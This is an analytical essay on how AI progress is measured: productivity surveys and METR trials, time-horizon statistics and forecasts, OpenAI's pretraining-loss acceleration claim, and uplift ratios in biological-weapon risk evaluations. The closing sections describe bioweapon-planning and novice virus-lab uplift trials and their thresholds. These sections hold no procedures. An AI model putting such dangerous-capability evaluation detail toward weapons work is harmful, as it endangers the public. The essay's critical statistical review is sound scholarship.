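| 4 | Staff members' own estimates of their output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | Anthropic |
| 2.5 | Serial labor acceleration from coding agents alone | Kwa |
| 1.55 | Serial labor acceleration | Redwood Research |
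| Below 2 | Overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress | Anthropic |

Only Kwa and Greenblatt estimate the same quantity, so theirs is the only direct disagreement in the table. Greenblatt's estimate predates the figures on code, which may explain part of the gap. The other numbers could all be correct at once.

### Feeling faster and being faster

The fourfold figure comes from people's impressions of their own work, and such impressions can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

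The trial is strong evidence against taking self-reports literally, but it provides little information about current AI. The developers used early-2025 tools, often with little experience of them. Anthropic's staff have much better models and use them every day.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original group (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new group (−15% to +9%). Taking 18% less time is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero.

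METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it probably understated the benefit.

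METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours to count. One developer did not finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

Because trials have become difficult, METR has also tried to improve surveys. In early 2026, it asked 349 technical workers separate questions about how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was 3x, but the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI progress, because a speed figure can include quick work that was hardly worth doing.

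Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

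These surveys can influence risk assessments. When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR advises AI companies to define the question more carefully, use a large enough sample, and ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues. Managers may know better which work was valuable, but they may also have reasons to report that an expensive tool paid off.

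### Estimating the time saved from finished work

Records of what people produced avoid some of the problems with surveys. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time people actually spent. The estimated times were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the actual times. METR calls these multiples a soft upper bound on the true uplift, because people might not have done the same work without AI.

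Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced more work on 8.2% of their working days than an engineer could have done by hand in 24 hours. That share was roughly four times the 2.0% of a year earlier and almost twelve times the 0.7% of the third quarter of 2025.

Both comparisons start from very few cases. The 2.0% is two days out of 101 and the 0.7% is three out of 422, while the latest figure is about 69 out of 844. The increase is clear, but the exact multiple means little. The estimates of working time are also rough. Epoch AI had three language models make them, and for a typical code change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

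### Other comparisons in Anthropic's essay

Several other figures in *When AI builds itself* depend on the starting point. In one test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was and do not describe real training runs. Comparing the two models is more informative because both started from the same program.

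In another test, Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a detour, and asked models what to do next. A Claude model acting as judge, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Because of how the moments were selected, this result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

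Anthropic explains the selection and reports both results, the second in a footnote. The selection is less of a problem for tracking improvement, which is how Anthropic uses the test. On the same 129 moments, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 51% in November 2025.

A third comparison concerns whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, but they worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent about 80. The agents' computing cost about $18,000, so a company choosing between them and human researchers would want to compare the results at equal cost. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

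## From success rates to time horizons and forecasts

Productivity multiples describe work that people have already done, but forecasters want a measure they can extend into the future. Success rates are poorly suited to this because they cannot rise above 100%. METR's time horizon has no such upper limit. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

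### From passes and failures to hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most of the tasks, METR paid professionals to attempt them, timed the attempts, and took the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR had no successful human attempt, a researcher estimated the time.

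A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results. If a model has a horizon of *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

σ( *b*(ln *h* − ln *t*) ),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores. The slope *b* determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*b*. On a task exactly as long as the horizon, the odds are even. METR picks the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

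The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The length of task that the model completes with probability *p* is

*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*).

At 50%, the expression in brackets is 1, so the answer is *h*. At 80%, the expression is one quarter. With a slope of 0.6, one quarter to the power of 1/0.6 is about 0.1, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 1.2 hours at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 is close to this example, so a headline could truthfully give its horizon as 12 hours or as a little over one hour.

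The formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could reach 99% on tasks of any length.

### What doubles when a horizon doubles

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of task that AI can complete at a fixed success rate doubles in that time. With a slope of 0.6, doubling that horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

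| Chance of success before | Chance after the horizon doubles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% |

The model will fail 40% of the time instead of 50% on tasks as long as its old horizon. Raising its success rate on those tasks from 50% to 90% takes about five doublings of the horizon, or roughly three years at seven months each. A tenfold increase in the horizon raises a 50% success rate to 80%, which could decide whether a company uses the model at all.

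Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR puts GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour, so models passed through most of this range in about two years. Some of the growth in that period may have required little new ability.

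### How firm the estimates are

METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, wrote that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. With the larger set of tasks, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. METR calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, the same random redrawing it used to compare harnesses. The intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to double it, and they are wider for models near the top of the range. Even an interval of the usual width would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere between 6 and 24 hours.

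Time horizon estimates also depend on the method of analysis. According to *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), a minor blog, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours. In March, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep slopes. Alexander Barry then recalculated the horizon in several ways for METR.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
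|---|---|
| Original, February 2026 | 14.5 hours |
| Without the penalty on steep slopes | 12 hours |
| If it had passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the lengths | 5.3 hours |

In the third row, oddly, better results on short tasks lower the horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible for so strong a model, so the best fit is a gentler curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where success really falls away. When Barry changed the failures on short tasks to successes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over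 2 hours. Careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore help a model set a record for the 50% horizon.

Removing the penalty on steep slopes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so this error had also made progress look slightly faster.

Barry tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the missing results. The best predictions came from a curve with the same slope for every model, which implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the new estimates generally stayed within METR's confidence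 intervals.

The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The horizon drops to 7.2 hours on private tasks almost entirely because a few public tasks in AI research are left out. Opus 4.5's success rates on four of these tasks ranged from 0% to 50%, while Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%. The scores may well be genuine, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks and Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task. Even so, a horizon that falls by 40% when a handful of tasks are removed is a weak basis for comparing two models.

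The human times are also rough. Barry estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry's correction for this could reasonably be anything from 0% to 60%.

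In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If one model is listed at 20 hours and another at 40, a reader can conclude only that both are near or beyond the limit of the test.

METR has since added harder tasks. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also introduced a METR Capability Index and reported that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment.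 When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

### What the hours do not mean

If a model has a 5-hour time horizon, the five hours are how long the tasks take people. They are not how long the model can work alone, which is the first misreading on Kwa's list for METR. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

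A 2-hour horizon means a 50% average success rate across 2-hour tasks, not a 50% chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats the same task may therefore see the model always succeed or always fail.

The people in the comparison have an average of about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project could finish many of the same tasks sooner, so a model with an 8-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

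Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A headline such as "AI can do five-hour tasks" should therefore specify the kind of task.

A model's time horizon does not directly measure the share of work that people can hand over to it. Some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa adds that when the horizon doubles and a model needs help half as often, each remaining failure may be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

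### Seven months, four months or ten times a year

METR's first trend line, from 2025, showed the time horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 update supports several other estimates. The yearly growth in this table is calculated from the doubling time on the newer tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
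|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 2019 row combines their old estimates with new ones for later models. Some commentators say that horizons now grow "10 times a year", a doubling time of 110 days. That almost exactly matches the trend since 2024 on the older tasks, but the newer tasks give 17 times a year and the full period only 3.6. Newsroom America wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that is roughly the later figure for models since 2023.

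Part of the speed-up since 2023 comes from the change of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the mix of difficulty is probably slightly different in the new tasks. It describes progress as 20% more rapid on them because the doubling time is about a fifth shorter, at 131 days instead of 165. The same change is a 26% increase in doublings per year, so the percentage depends on whether one compares doubling times or doublings per year.

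Critics have good reasons to doubt the recent part of the trend. Only 31 of the tasks take people 8 hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of them. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that if the time estimates for the rest are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. The tasks aren't a random sample of work, because METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. Human time may not always measure difficulty for AI. A programming job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate.

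METR argues that a trend over many years does not require an exact figure for any one model. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by including the failed human attempts that METR leaves out and accounting for uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the error vary with task length and could change the slope.

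An error in the latest time horizon changes the estimated doubling time more when the period is short. Over six years, a 196-day doubling time means about 11 doublings. If the last horizon is half the published value, there were only about 10, and the doubling time is 215 days, or 10% longer. Over a single year with an 89-day doubling time, the same error reduces about four doublings to three, and the doubling time becomes 118 days, a third longer. The evidence for rapid growth since 2019 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for exactly how fast horizons are growing now.

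### Did progress speed up?

Other measures could help settle this, if they do not share METR's weaknesses. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics, including METR's horizons and its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. Three of the four showed progress speeding up around the time developers introduced reasoning models. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index based on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions.

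Three measures that agree are more convincing than one, but critics suspect that the same artifact affects all three, since a change in how designers choose tasks could bend several trend lines at once. The WeirdML result is consistent with both explanations, because the speed-up could be real but limited to certain kinds of work, or it could be an artifact that WeirdML avoids.

The number of months a model stays in the lead is an easily interpreted measure of pace, and it doesn't require a scale with equal steps of ability. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. But shorter leads could mean that more companies are competing rather than that each is improving faster.

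It also matters whose progress the chart shows. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, argues that the overall speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress on the ECI did not change then, but it also roughly doubled in late 2025. Someone who counts both doublings might think that AI was advancing four times as fast as before, although each company had sped up only once. The second speed-up might then reflect Anthropic's delayed benefit from training reasoning models on a large scale, not AI starting to accelerate its own development.

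That question became prominent in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from an ordinary improvement in training, which is the issue nostalgebraist raised.

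### From trend lines to dates

The simplest forecast extends METR's trend line. METR originally predicted that models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings. A doubling time of 196 days gives early 2028, 131 days gives mid-2027, and 89 days gives January 2027. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 6 hours, each date is one doubling time later, or about three to six and a half months. METR's 228 tasks couldn't confirm any of these forecasts, because METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, far short of 167.

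The practical meaning of a one-month horizon is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve colleagues and feedback. Kwa notes that a model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who has a manager's usual guidance, or might need no guidance at all. Results on METR's tasks cannot show which is true.

Some published models assume that the doublings themselves will get faster. The argument is that an AI as capable as people at everything would have an infinite horizon, and a line with a constant doubling time never gets there. Suppose the next doubling takes *T* days and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. All the remaining doublings together take

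*T* / (1 − *r*)

days. If *T* is 131 days and each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in about 3.6 years. If each is 5% shorter, it takes 7.2 years, and if they stay the same length, it never happens.

Past data can hardly distinguish these cases. Five doublings would take 536 days if each is 10% shorter than the last, and 593 days if each is 5% shorter. The 57-day difference is smaller than the effect of misjudging the last horizon by a factor of two. Forecasts that depend on the shortening can therefore vary by decades. The AI Futures Project's model uses the growth of horizons to estimate when the first "Automated Coder" will arrive. Kwa reports that one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling becomes, can move that date between 2028 and 2050.

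Kwa built a simpler version with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, the model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which assumptions produce that date, but the assumptions are just as uncertain.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, used its finding to derive a much earlier date. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But an estimate that capabilities now advance twice as fast does not show that the rate will double again, and the interval includes a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

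### Pretraining loss and "seven times faster"

The most dramatic recent claim about the pace of progress is that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and loss measures its prediction error. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated the figure in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, using OpenAI's record of its models' loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published that record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed the measure as a shared standard for the industry.

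Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, notes the probability the model assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. If the probability is 40%, the result is 0.92. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the average of these results over all the tokens in the test.

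overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model about 0.76. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token, if "typical" means the geometric mean. In Cotra and Denain's fit to OpenAI's models, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The second number is 7.1 times the first.

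This is a ratio of two slopes, and the earlier slope was very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. If loss had not changed at all, the ratio would have been infinite.

Most of the improvement in those years came after pretraining, when developers used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Loss does not capture this improvement. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The comparison therefore uses as its baseline a period when loss did not reflect most of the progress. If pretraining supplied one seventh of all progress before 2026, and progress from pretraining then became seven times as fast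 while everything else continued as before, overall progress would be 13/7, or about 1.9, times as fast.

The ratio could also understate the change in ability. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so loss has an unknown floor above zero. If the floor is 0.5, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the loss that better models could avoid. If the floor is 0.2, it removes only 11%. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI began to see groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Small decreases in loss may therefore matter a great deal, but their size does not show how much.

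Loss is an average per token, so its denominator can also change. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new method divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text exactly as well as before would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. That increase would hide more than four years of improvement at the earlier rate. If something like this happened, the slope before 2026 is too small and the ratio of seven is too large.

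The choice of test text also affects the loss. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, and a model trained on more similar code would predict it better without necessarily being more capable elsewhere. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used benchmarks instead of loss to compare models trained on different data. Veličković (2026) also warns against blindly trusting perplexity when choosing between models. As an extreme case, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

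The bend in OpenAI's curve is probably real, but it may reflect one company catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better baseline than the slow years. Cotra and Denain's two slopes average a little under 0.05 a year from 2022 to late 2026, so the recent pace is three to four times that average.

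The figure of seven also depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as about four to ten times. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster decline in that curve in 2026, but a less clear one. The two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

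Neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching change in early 2026. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested an explanation, which Techkoll calls a hypothesis. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as for long reasoning, and improving this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mainly from better use of output tokens and its recent progress more from pretraining, the loss trend could bend sharply while overall capability kept rising at about the same pace.

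## Uplift ratios in judgments of dangerous capability

Before each launch, a developer has to judge whether the new model is dangerous. The largest developers have written rules for this, in which they describe a level of ability, called a threshold, and promise stricter safeguards for any model that reaches it.

AI companies mostly define their thresholds for dangerous capability in words. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon. Neither wording includes a number, so each company has to decide how much help is meaningful or significant.

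Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. A model's high score on a biology test does not measure uplift, because novices may be unable to use the model's answers, or may be able to find the same information with a search engine. Anthropic therefore argues for comparing AI with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. In an uplift trial, one group does a task with AI and the internet, while a control group has only the internet.

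Human uplift trials have been rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-4 with experts and students, so the comparison presumably covers only models current in mid-2025.

### Risk ratio and risk difference

The risk ratio and the risk difference are two common ways to state the result of an uplift trial. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The risk difference is the first rate minus the second. Both names come from medicine, where the "risk" is usually the chance of falling ill, but here it is the chance of completing the task.

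| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 20 |
| 30% | 90% | 3 | 60 points | 600 |

Both rows are a threefold uplift. In the first, 97 of every 100 people still fail with AI help, and in the second, nearly everyone succeeds. As with relative gains in benchmark scores, the starting rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If the control group's success rate is *p*, the ratio can never exceed

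1 / *p*.

When 1% of the control group succeeds, the uplift ratio can reach 100, but when 30% succeeds, it cannot go above about 3.3. A company that uses a ratio as a warning threshold therefore has to make sure that the control group's success rate is low enough for the ratio to reach it.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

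| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and that an uplift of at least 5 times, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk. With a control score of 25%, even a group whose plans all earned full marks would have reached a ratio of only 4 and fallen short of the upper threshold.

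The alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, could not be met either. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, any group could gain at most 0.75 over a control score of 25%. This criterion is also redundant, because a gain of 0.8 is possible only if the control group scores 20% or less, and any such gain makes the ratio at least 5.

The lower threshold could be reached, since 2.8 times the control group's average of 25% is 70%. Opus 4's 63% was seven points short. But the ratio is very sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 22%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of 2.9. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would reduce the average by that much.

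The system card does not define the "±". With nine people per group, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.4 to 4.4 if the "±" is a 95% margin, 0.8 to 7.5 if it is a standard error, and 1.7 to 3.6 if it is the standard deviation of individual scores. All three intervals include the lower threshold of 2.8, so the trial could not show which side of it Opus 4 was on.

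Anthropic judged the uplift ratio of 2.53 close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out dangerous capability, and released Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional action". The unreachable upper threshold therefore did no harm in this case, but it could not have served as a warning.

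The 2.53 compares average marks on a rubric, not success rates. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so if success means a plan without any, both groups had a success rate of zero and the ratio is undefined. People with Opus 4 wrote plans that earned two and a half times as many marks, which is some evidence of useful help, but it does not mean that they were two and a half times as likely to succeed in an attack. Anthropic calls such written exercises much weaker than realistic tests because they leave out practical skills and access to materials.

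In February 2026, Anthropic's risk report listed the result again, with "2.8× uplift" as the ASL-3 threshold. It omitted the range between 2.8 and 5, in which the original card had left the level of risk undetermined.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead of written plans. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that model parts of making a virus, using harmless materials. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

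The researchers registered their main outcome in advance: completion of all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three.

This table gives the results for everyone who entered the trial. For four of the five single tasks, the success rates can be calculated from the reported differences and ratios.

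| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
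| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

AI helped most with RNA measurement when judged by the ratio of successes, but most with cell culture when judged by the difference. In RNA measurement, 8 people succeeded with AI and 5 without it. Cell culture had 53 successes with AI and 42 without it, a ratio of only 1.25. The cell culture ratio could not have exceeded 1.8, because more than half of the control group succeeded.

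The cell culture task also provides the best evidence that AI helped. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. They argue that no adjustment is needed because each task measures a separate skill. OpenAI did adjust for multiple tests when it analyzed the five stages of its GPT-4 study.

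### "No significant difference"

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but a newspaper would mislead readers by summarizing this as "AI does not help novices make viruses". The interval for the difference runs from almost 10 percentage points in the control group's favor to 7 in the AI group's, and a gain of 7 points over a base of 6.6% would more than double the completion rate. Three more successes in the AI group would have changed the observed ratio from 0.79 to 1.4.

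Hong and colleagues had expected the tasks to be much easier, with 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group completing all three. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 77 forecasters and specialists predicted the results beforehand. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the control group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

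After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks, the observed ratio is below 1, but the model gives 1.32 because it also uses results from the other tasks. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, though the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

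The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised completion of the core tasks to 40%, as the planners expected, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished instead of 4.

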